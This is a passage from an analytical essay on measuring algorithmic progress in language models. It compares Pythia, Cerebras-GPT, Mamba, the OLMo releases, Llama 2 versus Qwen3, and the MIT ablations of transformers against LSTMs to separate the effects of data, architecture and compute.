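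Pythia also includes a second set of models in the same eight sizes, trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Deduplication reduced the corpus to 207 billion tokens, so these models made about one and a half passes through it to reach 300 billion.

A regression on the 16 Pythia models can estimate the effects of size and of one change to the corpus, deduplication. As in the Llama 2 family, the models share a token count and a release date, so the regression cannot estimate a date effect, and its slope on compute is the slope on size. Both suites also use the same architecture.

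The effect of size is clear. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) tested three of the larger Pythia models in both versions and reported their loss on the Pile's test text and their average accuracy on seven tests of everyday reasoning.

| Pythia size | Loss, standard Pile | Loss, deduplicated Pile | Accuracy, standard Pile | Accuracy, deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 1.720 | 1.724 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
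| 6.9 billion | 1.626 | 1.644 | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| 12 billion | 1.582 | 1.601 | 56.2% | 56.4% |

Deduplication made the loss slightly worse and accuracy slightly better, so the direction of the data effect depends on the test. Dey and colleagues expected the higher loss because the test text comes from the standard Pile, and the other models' training data may have included duplicates of it. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication in their tests. The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of duplicates. The Pile's creators deliberately repeated some of the better sources, so removing copies changed the mixture too. In addition, training the deduplicated suite repeated half of its text.

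Pythia's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its methods. The paper appeared in April 2023, but the design largely follows GPT-3, from 2020. The main changes include rotary position embeddings, published in 2021, and a way of running two parts of each layer in parallel, which GPT-J introduced the same year. The team chose consistency over performance, for example by using parallel layers even in small models, where other researchers had advised against them.

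Even Pythia's release date is ambiguous. EleutherAI published a preliminary version of the suite, then replaced it on March 31, 2023, with models retrained under more uniform settings. The team expected no important change in the results and found none. A progress regression that used the later date would treat Pythia as newer even though its performance had not meaningfully changed. It would also count Pythia as evidence of slow progress in 2023, although the suite mostly shows what a 2021 design could do.

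### Comparing developers on the Pile

Both Dey et al. and Gu and Dao measured Pythia alongside other Pile-trained models, so Pythia can serve as a common reference. The next table combines their results. The two loss columns use different tokenizers and different held-out portions of the Pile, so values are comparable only within a column. The last column is the natural logarithm of Gu and Dao's published perplexities.

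| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Loss, Dey and colleagues | Loss, Gu and Dao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4 | 300 | – | 2.016 |
| RWKV | 1.5 | 300 | – | 2.041 |
| Mamba | 1.4 | 300 | – | 1.917 |
| Pythia | 2.8 | 300 | 1.720 | 1.907 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7 | 53 | 1.834 | – |
| RWKV | 3 | 300 | – | 1.946 |
| Mamba | 2.8 | 300 | – | 1.828 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 300 | 1.626 | 1.873 |
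| GPT-J | 6.1 | about 400 | 1.613 | – |
| Cerebras-GPT | 6.7 | 133 | 1.704 | – |
| RWKV | 7.4 | 300 | – | 1.842 |
| Pythia | 12 | 300 | 1.582 | – |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13 | 257 | 1.572 | – |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | about 470 | 1.519 | – |

To turn these losses into compute multipliers, we need to know how much compute a given loss usually costs on this corpus. Dey and colleagues fitted a curve to their own models, which they trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found to be most efficient:

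L = (C / 5.984 × 10^22)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

Solving for C gives the compute that a typical Cerebras-GPT run would need to reach a given loss. Reaching GPT-J's loss of 1.613, for example, would take 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-J used 1.7 × 10^22, so its efficiency relative to Cerebras-GPT is 0.89.

| Model | Year | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute on the Cerebras-GPT curve (FLOP) | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
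| GPT-J 6.1B | 2021 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.89 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 2022 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2023 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 4.3 × 10^21 | 0.71 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2023 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.93 |
| Pythia 12B | 2023 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.93 |
| Cerebras-GPT 2.7B | 2023 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.17 |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 2023 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 0.82 |
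| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 2023 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 1.10 |

Trained on the same corpus, these transformers show almost no progress in efficiency from 2021 to 2023. Cerebras-GPT came out 21 months after GPT-J, but its 13-billion-parameter version is about 1.2 times as efficient, and its 6.7-billion-parameter version is slightly less efficient. If compute needs had halved every 8.4 months, the rate in the 2024 preprint, the newer models would have been five to six times as efficient as GPT-J.

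We can't conclude that the missing factor of five came from data, because Cerebras and EleutherAI weren't trying to use the best available methods. A year of progress in the field therefore wouldn't necessarily have improved their models. Dey and colleagues say that they trained well-established architectures and left recent features such as rotary embeddings for future work.

Mamba shows what newer methods could achieve. Mamba 2.8B was trained on the same number of tokens as Pythia 2.8B, with the same tokenizer and context length, and its loss is 0.079 lower. The Cerebras-GPT curve uses a different tokenizer scale, so Mamba's loss has to be converted before the two can be compared. Pythia 2.8B scores 1.720 on the curve's scale and 1.907 on Mamba's, a ratio of 0.902, so Mamba's 1.828 becomes about 1.65. On the curve, reaching that loss takes 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP and reaching Pythia's takes 4.3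 × 10^21, which gives a compute multiplier of about 2.3. The same calculation at 1.4 billion parameters gives about 2.6. Both figures are rough, but they agree with Gu and Dao's observation that Mamba generally matches models twice its size.

Mamba's lead over Pythia doesn't depend on its state-space design. In separate runs on the Pile, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Gu and Dao found that Transformer++ performed about as well as Mamba. Transformer++ takes features from Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models, including a different activation function, simpler normalization and higher learning rates. Most of Mamba's lead therefore seems to come from updates any developer could have made without changing the data, some of them to the training recipe rather than the architecture.

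RWKV was a month newer than Pythia but did slightly worse at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) found a similar order on WikiText-2, with Mamba ahead of Pythia and Pythia ahead of RWKV at every size except the smallest, where Pythia and RWKV tied. RWKV appears to lead at about 7 billion parameters, but Pythia's figure there looks doubtful. From 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters, Pythia's loss falls by 5.5% in Dey and colleagues' results but by only 1.7% in Gu and Dao's. If the ratio between the two sets of results were the same at 6.9 billion as at 2.8 billion, Pythia 6.9B would score about 1.80 and beat RWKV's 1.842.

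Mamba came out eight months after Pythia, so a date term fitted to the two families' release dates would have compute needs halving about every seven months, in line with the published trend even though the corpus is fixed. If Pythia's design is instead dated to 2021, the same gain took about two and a half years, and the halving time is about two years. We can't determine from these models which rate is right, because that depends on whether the date refers to the release or to the methods.

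### What still differs between Pile-trained models

The number of training tokens has the largest effect. At about 2.7 billion parameters, Pythia has a much lower loss than Cerebras-GPT, but it trained on almost six times as many tokens. Pythia looks better when we compare models of equal size, but Cerebras-GPT looks better at equal compute, because a larger network trained on less text would have reached Pythia's loss with less compute. Dey and colleagues found that Pythia's disadvantage shrank steadily as its models approached 20 tokens per parameter, and the 12-billion-parameter model was only 0.3% above the Cerebras-GPT curve. Most of the difference in efficiency between the two families therefore comes from how the developers divided compute between model size and training tokens, and little of it comes from architecture.

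Tokenizers are harder to compare. Cerebras-GPT uses GPT-2's vocabulary, while Pythia, RWKV and Mamba use one that EleutherAI built from the Pile. Dey and colleagues converted every loss to GPT-2 tokens, which puts the losses in the same units but doesn't remove the tokenizer's effect on training. A model whose tokenizer fits more text into each token trains on more text in 300 billion tokens and can use more preceding text in a context of 2,048. RWKV had a context of only 1,024 tokens, which may explain part of its weaker result.

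Tuning also affects loss. Dey and colleagues retrained five of their models with a method called maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial parameter values and learning rates so that settings found on a small network also work on a larger one. Average loss fell by 0.43%, equivalent to about 8% of compute on their curve, though the original settings did better at two of the five sizes. But the standard deviation around the curve fell from 0.66% to 0.04%, so much of the earlier scatter probably came from imperfect settings.

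Finally, two runs with identical settings can give different results, because a random seed determines the initial parameter values and the order of the text. Dey and colleagues put the standard deviation of loss between such runs at around 0.35%. At a loss of 1.6, this is equivalent to a difference of about 7% in compute, so the typical error in comparing two runs is about 10%. The twofold gap between Mamba and Pythia is far larger than that, but the differences among the transformers often aren't.

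van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, looked at seeds in more detail. They trained nine new versions of each of five small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the initial values and the way the text was shuffled. With the originals, this gave ten runs at each size. Average performance was mostly stable, although models of the same size often gave different answers to individual questions.

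Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were among the ten runs with 410 million parameters, and both showed sudden spikes in loss during training. A regression usually has just one run of each model, so a researcher can't tell whether a poor result reflects the design or an unlucky seed. The study can't show how often such outliers occur in larger models, where almost nobody can afford ten runs.

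The smallest Pythia in Gu and Dao's comparison, with 160 million parameters, has a reported perplexity of 29.64 on the Pile, compared with 10.56 for a Mamba of similar size. Taken literally, that gap implies a compute multiplier of more than 400. The tie with RWKV on WikiText-2 suggests that the model is not nearly so weak, so the Pile figure may reflect a problem with the evaluation. I left it out of the table, but an automated regression would include it, and that one number could badly skew the result.

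### Matching models by corpus, architecture and tokenizer

Mayilvahanan and colleagues carried out the most systematic comparison of models with shared corpora, using more than 6,000 checkpoints from their own Llama and Mamba runs and from published models. To study the effect of corpus, architecture or tokenizer, they compared models that differed in that factor but shared the other two. They didn't have enough computing power to train every combination.

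"Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws" plots each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another. As a model trains, both losses fall and its checkpoints trace a curve. Changing the training corpus moved the curve a long way, but changing the architecture from Llama to Mamba hardly moved it. The tokenizer, model size, context length and optimizer settings also had little effect.

It would be easy to read this as evidence that data drives progress and architecture doesn't, but the curves don't measure efficiency. Suppose that loss on texts x and y depends on compute as follows:

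L_x = E_x + a·C^(−p)

L_y = E_y + b·C^(−q)

Eliminating C gives the relation between the two losses:

L_y = E_y + K·(L_x − E_x)^κ

where κ = q/p and K = b/a^κ. This is the form of curve that Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted. Now suppose a better architecture has a compute multiplier of 10 on both texts. Replacing C with 10C lowers both losses, but the 10 cancels when C drops out, so the curve stays the same. Each model just moves further along it. An architecture could therefore save 90% of the compute and still appear to have no effect.

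Similarly, a new corpus with a multiplier of 10 on every text wouldn't move the curve. The curve moves when a corpus helps more with one text than with another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' result shows that models learn different things from different corpora, but not which corpus is better or how much compute it saves.

The result does add something to the comparison of architectures. If Llama and Mamba lie on nearly the same curve, the advantage of one over the other must be worth about the same amount of compute on both texts. A single multiplier for an architecture is then a reasonable summary, at least for these two designs at around 400 million parameters. (There are exceptions even here. Some published Llama models deviated from the team's own Llama curves on the same corpus, perhaps because they used the same parameters for reading and predicting tokens.)

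In Gao and colleagues' experiment, whether filtered or raw web pages ranked higher depended on the test text. This makes a single multiplier for a corpus much harder to justify, since a multiplier that a regression estimates on one benchmark may not apply to any other.

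## Successive OLMo releases and other series from one developer

Developers differ in how well they tune their training runs and how they test their models, and these differences can appear in a regression as effects of the corpus or the architecture. Comparing successive models from one developer avoids this problem if the developer tunes and tests them the same way, because the effects of tuning and testing then cancel when a researcher subtracts one model's loss from the other's.

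In the notation of the earlier regression, and leaving out noise, the difference between two releases is

ln L₂ − ln L₁ = −b·(ln C₂ − ln C₁) − θ_Q·ΔQ − θ_A·ΔA

ΔQ is the change in corpus quality and ΔA is the change in architecture quality, which again includes the training recipe. The developer's habits no longer appear in the equation, but the last two terms are still added together. The comparison can separate them only if one stayed the same, so the researcher needs a full record of what the developer changed.

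The OLMo series, developed by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is unusually well documented. Nathan Lambert, who works on the models, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that Ai2 publishes each model's training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, along with a detailed report.

### What Ai2 changed from release to release

*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first model in February 2024. Ai2 trained it on Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. In November 2024, Ai2 released OLMo 2, which is described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). It used new mixtures of text for the main training run and for mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen collection.

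Ai2 later added a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. According to *OLMo 2 32B*, the model used the same two mixtures as the November models, but Ai2 rewrote the training code and changed the post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) then introduced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and a new corpus, Dolma 3. Two more releases built on Olmo 3 within four months.

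| Step | Pretraining text | Network | Training recipe | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 to OLMo 2 32B | Same | Larger | New training code | Changed |
| OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 | Changed | Context 16 times longer | Long-context training on scientific documents | Changed |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Same | Same | Same | 21 more days of reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 7B to Olmo Hybrid 7B | Changed | Most attention layers replaced | New learning-rate schedule, larger mid-training batches | Nearly the same |

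The two steps that kept the same pretraining text can't be used to measure progress in architecture. OLMo 2 32B differs from the smaller OLMo 2 models mainly in size, and Olmo 3.1 Think has the same network as its predecessor. A progress regression would treat only the step from OLMo 2 to Olmo 3 as a generation of improvement, and everything in the table changed in that step.

Even models from the same release can differ in their training text. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 32B on an improved version of the mixture it had used for Olmo 3 7B, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size as cleanly as comparing Pythia models does. *OLMoE* (2024) added a mixture-of-experts model to the series, which has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them for each token.

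Ai2 also changed the tests it used. Its suite for base models had 36 main tests by Olmo 3, counting different versions of the same questions separately. Twenty of these, including every mathematics and coding test, were not in the OLMo 2 suite. Researchers can still compare the two generations on MMLU and some other older tests, but averages over each generation's own suite are not comparable because they cover different tests.

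Ai2's engineering practice has also changed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of Ai2's training software for mixture-of-experts models, including a new way of dividing work among processors. Five of the paper's eleven authors, including the first author of the original OLMo paper, list their contribution as work done while at Ai2. A regression with a constant for each developer assumes that the developer's staff and methods stay the same, which may not hold after two or three years.

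### How closely Olmo Hybrid matches Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid comes closest to changing only the architecture. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Olmo 3 7B, in which three of every four layers use sliding-window attention, which can directly access the most recent 4,096 tokens. They replaced these sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a memory of the text so far in a fixed-size matrix and update part of it at every token.

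There was a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Merrill and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that a network with both kinds of layer can solve problems that neither kind can solve alone. One example is following a series of swaps between variables and then looking up the item that one of them points to. In small experiments on this task, the hybrid network stayed essentially perfect as the problems got harder, while the transformer and the purely recurrent network got worse.

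The large model also did better. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens and matched its loss on a sample of web pages with 35% fewer. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* treats each saving in tokens as an equal percentage saving in compute because the two models have similar sizes and train at similar speeds. The compute multipliers are then 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96, on MMLU and 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.54, on web text.

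Olmo Hybrid came out about three and a half months after Olmo 3. A date term fitted to just these two models would therefore imply that compute needs halve every five and a half months on web text, or every three and a half months on MMLU.

Ai2 calls the comparison controlled, but Merrill and colleagues' description, "largely clean", is more accurate. They removed two of the network's 32 attention heads (parallel units within a layer) to keep its size and speed close to Olmo 3's. They also used a standard learning-rate schedule instead of the improvised one used for Olmo 3 7B. Most importantly, they trained on the improved data mixture from Olmo 3 32B. The newer model therefore has both a new architecture and better text, the confound that the comparison was supposed to avoid.

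A preliminary run on the older mixture showed similar trends early in training, so the new text is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. But these early trends don't show how many tokens the hybrid would have saved by the end of a six-trillion-token run.

### The matched runs at smaller scale

Merrill and colleagues also ran a properly matched comparison on much smaller models. They trained a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid, each in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text with the same optimizer settings. They measured each run's loss at five points, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 losses for each architecture. Each loss was an average over 11 kinds of text.

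The researchers then fitted the scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to each architecture separately. With all five constants free, the confidence intervals were too wide to show a difference in any of them. They therefore fixed both exponents at 0.22 and refitted the other three constants. B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the two 95% intervals did not overlap.

The difference in B looks small, but the low exponent magnifies it. If E and A are the same for both architectures, the hybrid needs fewer tokens by a factor of

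(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

Pairing opposite ends of the two intervals gives factors from 1.1 to 3.0. This is good evidence that the hybrid learns more from the same text, assuming the exponents are equal.

The advantage at larger scales is less certain. Merrill and colleagues project that token savings grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. At 10^22 FLOP, about ten times the compute of their largest matched run, they project that the hybrid's loss is 0.042 below the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 below to 0.06 above, so the hybrid could be worse.

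The curves also predict the loss of a model missing from the comparison, a transformer of Olmo 3 7B's size trained on the improved mixture. The predicted loss is 2.16, compared with 2.17 for the actual Olmo 3 7B, which used the older mixture, and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid. Before rounding, the two transformers differ by only about 0.006, so the new text and learning-rate schedule would account for roughly a fifth of the gap between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid.

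The estimated data effect of 0.006 is well within the error of the method. The same curve overestimated the loss of Olmo 3 32B by about 0.03, as much as the whole gap between the two 7-billion-parameter models.

The improved text could matter more for MMLU than for loss. At the end of the main training run, Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3 by 3.6 percentage points on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science and trailed by 1.7 points on a group in which models mostly write their own answers. Six sets of questions appear in both groups in different formats. Some of the hybrid's early lead may therefore have come from skill at multiple choice, which a model can learn from its training text. The pattern doesn't prove this, and after mid-training the hybrid led in both groups.

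Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 also used different methods for extending the context, which complicates comparing their results on long documents. On RULER, a test of how well models use long contexts, Ai2 reports scores of 85.0 for Olmo Hybrid and 70.9 for Olmo 3 with 64,000 tokens of text. With Olmo 3's extension method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9. Of the 14.1-point lead, 6.0 points therefore came with the new model and 8.1 with the new method. Merrill and colleagues don't report a score for Olmo 3 with the new method, so we can't tell how much of the 8.1 points a transformer would also have gained.

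Later studies of the pair have the same limits. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compares the predictions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid token by token. This can show where the two models differ, but a difference on some kind of text could come from the architecture or from how much of that text was in each model's training data.

### How much mid-training moves the scores

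The same results show how much scores can change when the architecture does not. The table gives both models' scores before and after mid-training. Ai2 did not use the last three tests while developing Olmo 3.

| Test | Olmo 3 7B, before | Olmo 3 7B, after | Olmo Hybrid 7B, before | Olmo Hybrid 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (three tests) | 23.3 | 59.8 | 27.0 | 61.2 |
| Coding (seven tests) | 19.6 | 32.1 | 17.1 | 32.9 |
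| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| DM Math (mathematics) | 15.7 | 23.8 | 13.2 | 23.7 |
| LBPP (coding) | 6.3 | 17.8 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.2 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 43.1 |

Mid-training raised Olmo 3's average on the main mathematics tests by 36.5 points. The two architectures differed by 3.7 points before mid-training and 1.4 points after it. For Olmo Hybrid, the researchers did two mid-training runs on 100 billion tokens each and merged the resulting models. Together, these runs used about 3% as many tokens as the main run. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.22, 3% more of the same text would cut the data penalty by less than 1%.

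Mid-training changes the training recipe as well as the data. For example, Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size for Olmo Hybrid, and merging two runs may itself improve a model. But most of the gain probably came from the new text, because both architectures gained similar amounts and a change of batch size seems unlikely to more than double a mathematics score.

It is harder to tell how much of this improvement was in general ability. On DM Math, which Ai2 had held out, Olmo 3 gained 8.1 points and Olmo Hybrid 10.5, far less than the 36.5 and 34.2 points they gained on the main mathematics tests. Text chosen to raise scores on the main tests may have taught the models skills that mainly help on those tests. But DM Math uses different kinds of questions, and scores on it may rise less with any training, so the gap doesn't directly measure overfitting.

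For coding, the gains on the main tests carried over almost completely to LBPP. Olmo 3 gained 12.5 points on the main tests and 11.5 on LBPP, and Olmo Hybrid gained 15.8 and 14.8. So a developer can choose text with particular tests in mind and still improve performance on others, though whether that happens seems to depend on the subject and the tests.

### Llama 2 and Qwen3

Comparing two models with nearly the same architecture is a more direct way to study the effect of data. In 2025, Beren Millidge compared Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. He estimates that a model trained on Llama 2's kind of text would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with an unlimited supply of that text. He concludes that almost all of the improvement came from Qwen3's training data,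 which was larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test.

Millidge thinks that from 2022 to 2024 developers mostly increased scale and improved their data while the core methods stayed the same. He still counts mid-training and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as major algorithmic advances, though both depend heavily on good data. He also sees signs that developers have recently become more willing to change architectures. He presents all this as a judgment from experience in the field, without detailed measurements.

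The first difficulty is that Qwen3 was also trained on far more text than Llama 2. *Olmo 3* reports that Qwen3 32B was trained on six times as many tokens as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, which implies more than 30 trillion, compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. For models of equal size, that is at least a 15-fold increase in compute, so some of the improvement came from scale, and a progress regression would attribute that part to compute.

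The scaling law supports Millidge's claim that scale can't explain everything. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, raising the number of tokens from 2 trillion to 33 trillion lowers the loss of a fixed network by about 0.04, and even unlimited tokens would lower it by less than 0.07. If Qwen3's loss is more than 0.07 below that of a Llama 2 model of the same size, more of the same text couldn't produce the difference.

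But Millidge's evidence is Qwen3's performance on tasks, and test scores can't be simply converted to loss. Losses on any one benchmark are also hard to interpret when models were trained on different text. The calculation shows that extra tokens have a limited effect on loss in this model of training, but we can't use it to estimate how large an advantage Qwen3's text gave it.

Some of the advantage may also come from preparation for particular tests. For example, newer models, including Qwen's, lost their lead on MMLU when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice. Such preparation is a form of training data, which supports Millidge's view, but the gains from it are a poor measure of general ability. Millidge partly agrees, as he expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on things nobody tests, such as knowledge of obscure internet posts from 2008.

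Post-training makes comparisons between released assistants even less reliable. Data Phoenix reports that an extra 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors raised Olmo 3.1 Think's score by more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The architecture and the pretraining corpus did not change.

Ai2's latest small models showed a still larger effect. In November 2026, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five open hybrid models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news report, reinforcement learning applied directly to the largest base model raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 37.4% to 77.3%. Such a gain is hard to classify as purely "data" or purely "algorithm", because reinforcement learning requires both a training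 method and problems to practice on.

A fair test of Millidge's argument would therefore compare base models, which have had no post-training, and confirm that their training recipes were as similar as their architectures.

### Replies to the data argument

Much of the online discussion of Millidge's argument concerned *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which attributes most of the gains it measured to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Its experiments and estimates put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies about 22,000-fold. One commenter pointed out that dividing the second figure by the first leaves a factor of only about 3 for everything else, and that on a naive reading, data contributed at most that factor over 11 years.

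That reading doesn't refute Millidge, as the same commenter noted, because both totals measure loss. Better data may improve task performance much more than it improves loss on ordinary text. The remaining factor of 3 also isn't an upper limit on data's effect on loss. That effect could be larger if the 22,000-fold estimate is too low or the 6,930-fold estimate is too high.

One of the study's co-authors gave a similar reply. The researchers don't claim that data fills the remaining gap, and their method leaves out many changes that make models more useful, such as training them to follow instructions. The co-author thinks that many specific innovations have produced many specific improvements, and that it is difficult to count them all in the same units.

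Another commenter thought the study suggested that algorithms had contributed more than Millidge allows. In the study's experiments, modern improvements made a 3-million-parameter transformer only about three times as efficient. The commenter said a community project got about a tenfold gain from roughly the same improvements on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. If such gains keep growing with scale, small experiments understate the contribution of algorithms, and less of the remaining progress looks like the result of better data. But two results from different projects are weak evidence of a trend, since the projects may also have differed in tuning and starting points.

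Others accepted that much of the progress is data progress but replied that it still counts as progress. A company can identify a skill that its models lack, build training material for it, add it to the next run and then move on to another skill. This is relevant to how long progress can continue and what it will cost, but not to how much of past progress came from data, which both sides could agree on.

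Millidge suggested testing this by training a 2022 architecture and recipe and a 2025 architecture and recipe, each on both a 2022 corpus such as the Pile and a 2025 corpus such as Qwen3's, with the same compute. He strongly expects the corpora to matter more but says he could be wrong. Alibaba hasn't released Qwen3's training text, so outsiders would need to use an open corpus in its place.

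## Experiments that vary the corpus and the model separately

A test much like the one Millidge proposed appeared in September 2026, using public corpora and much smaller models. Its results are easier to judge alongside simpler experiments, in which researchers either test several designs on one corpus or train one design on several corpora. In all of these experiments, the researcher chooses what to change, so the corpus and the model don't have to improve together.

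### Different models on the same corpus

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study led by Hans Gundlach, contains the most detailed experiments with a fixed corpus. Gundlach's team trained every network on C4, a filtered collection of web pages from April 2019, with GPT-2's tokenizer. Any difference in loss at equal compute therefore comes from the model rather than the corpus.

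The team began with ablations, which swap one component of a network and leave the rest alone. They started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. After each swap, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm after each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.87 |
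| SGD optimizer | AdamW optimizer | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm before each block | RMSNorm before each block | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule | Another | under 1.05 |

(LayerNorm and RMSNorm are two ways to keep the signals inside a network at a steady size.) None of these changes saved half the compute. All the changes the team tested, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, cut compute by less than a factor of 10 at this scale.

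Multiplying the separate gains overstates what they achieve together. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, while the product of the individual gains is 21.7. The team also built a "retro" transformer with four older components restored. The separate gains from updating those four multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The team suspects that components from the same period work better together. If so, swapping one component at a time would measure the mismatch between old and new components as well as the value of the component itself.

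The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs, and the same comparisons on individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. Both are still below the products, but 2.7 is only about a quarter below 3.55. The models compared are also very weak, since a loss of 5.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 200.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Savings measured on tiny networks may not hold for large ones. To find out, Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the best results of each kind with

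L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that the team assumes no model can get below on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern transformer equal gives the compute multiplier. The transformer needs compute proportional to C_LSTM^(0.067/0.093), so its advantage grows as

C_LSTM^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C_LSTM^0.28

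Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 1.9. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the gap between them hardly changes with scale.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

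| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better split between parameters and tokens | 3.7 |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| All of these | about 3,360 |

The second row shows the saving from Chinchilla's correction to an influential 2020 rule, which put too much compute into larger networks and too little into more text. The saving is calculated from published scaling laws, and the team concedes that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

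An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000, which is 6.5 times the revised figure, so the gap is twice as wide as the one commenters debated when discussing Millidge's argument.

A growing advantage also makes the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach's team imagines a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, in line with the historical trend. The series gains about 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so by that baseline it makes no progress. A date term could still record progress over the series, even though nobody invents anything or improves a corpus during it.

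The weak point is how far the results are extrapolated. Ho objected in his essay for Epoch AI that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they are meant to explain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* now includes a sensitivity analysis that supports his objection. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents changes by 25%, while the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP stays the same, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM exponent is also uncertain because researchers have published little about how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

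Gundlach's team did no experiments on corpora. From other studies, it estimated that better data had saved at most a factor of 3 and better tokenizers a factor of 1.68, but it considered both estimates too uncertain to include in the total. Including them would raise the total from 3,360 to about 17,000, which is close to 22,000. That agreement means little when the total could be seven times smaller or ten times larger. These results are consistent with data having contributed nothing or far more than a factor of 3.

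### Adding up the known innovations

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used the MIT results and readers' suggestions to estimate the gains from known innovations. He thinks that the transformer made a huge difference and that later improvements to architecture, optimizers and similar parts of the method have probably raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and about 2 for everything the MIT team didn't test.

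Byrnes leaves several things out of that factor of 10. He writes that methods for handling long contexts are probably very important, but he couldn't find a way to quantify them. Faster code and better use of hardware have a ceiling, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. He puts better data in a separate category. He has never trained a language model and says he wrote quickly, so his numbers are best taken as a well-argued guess.

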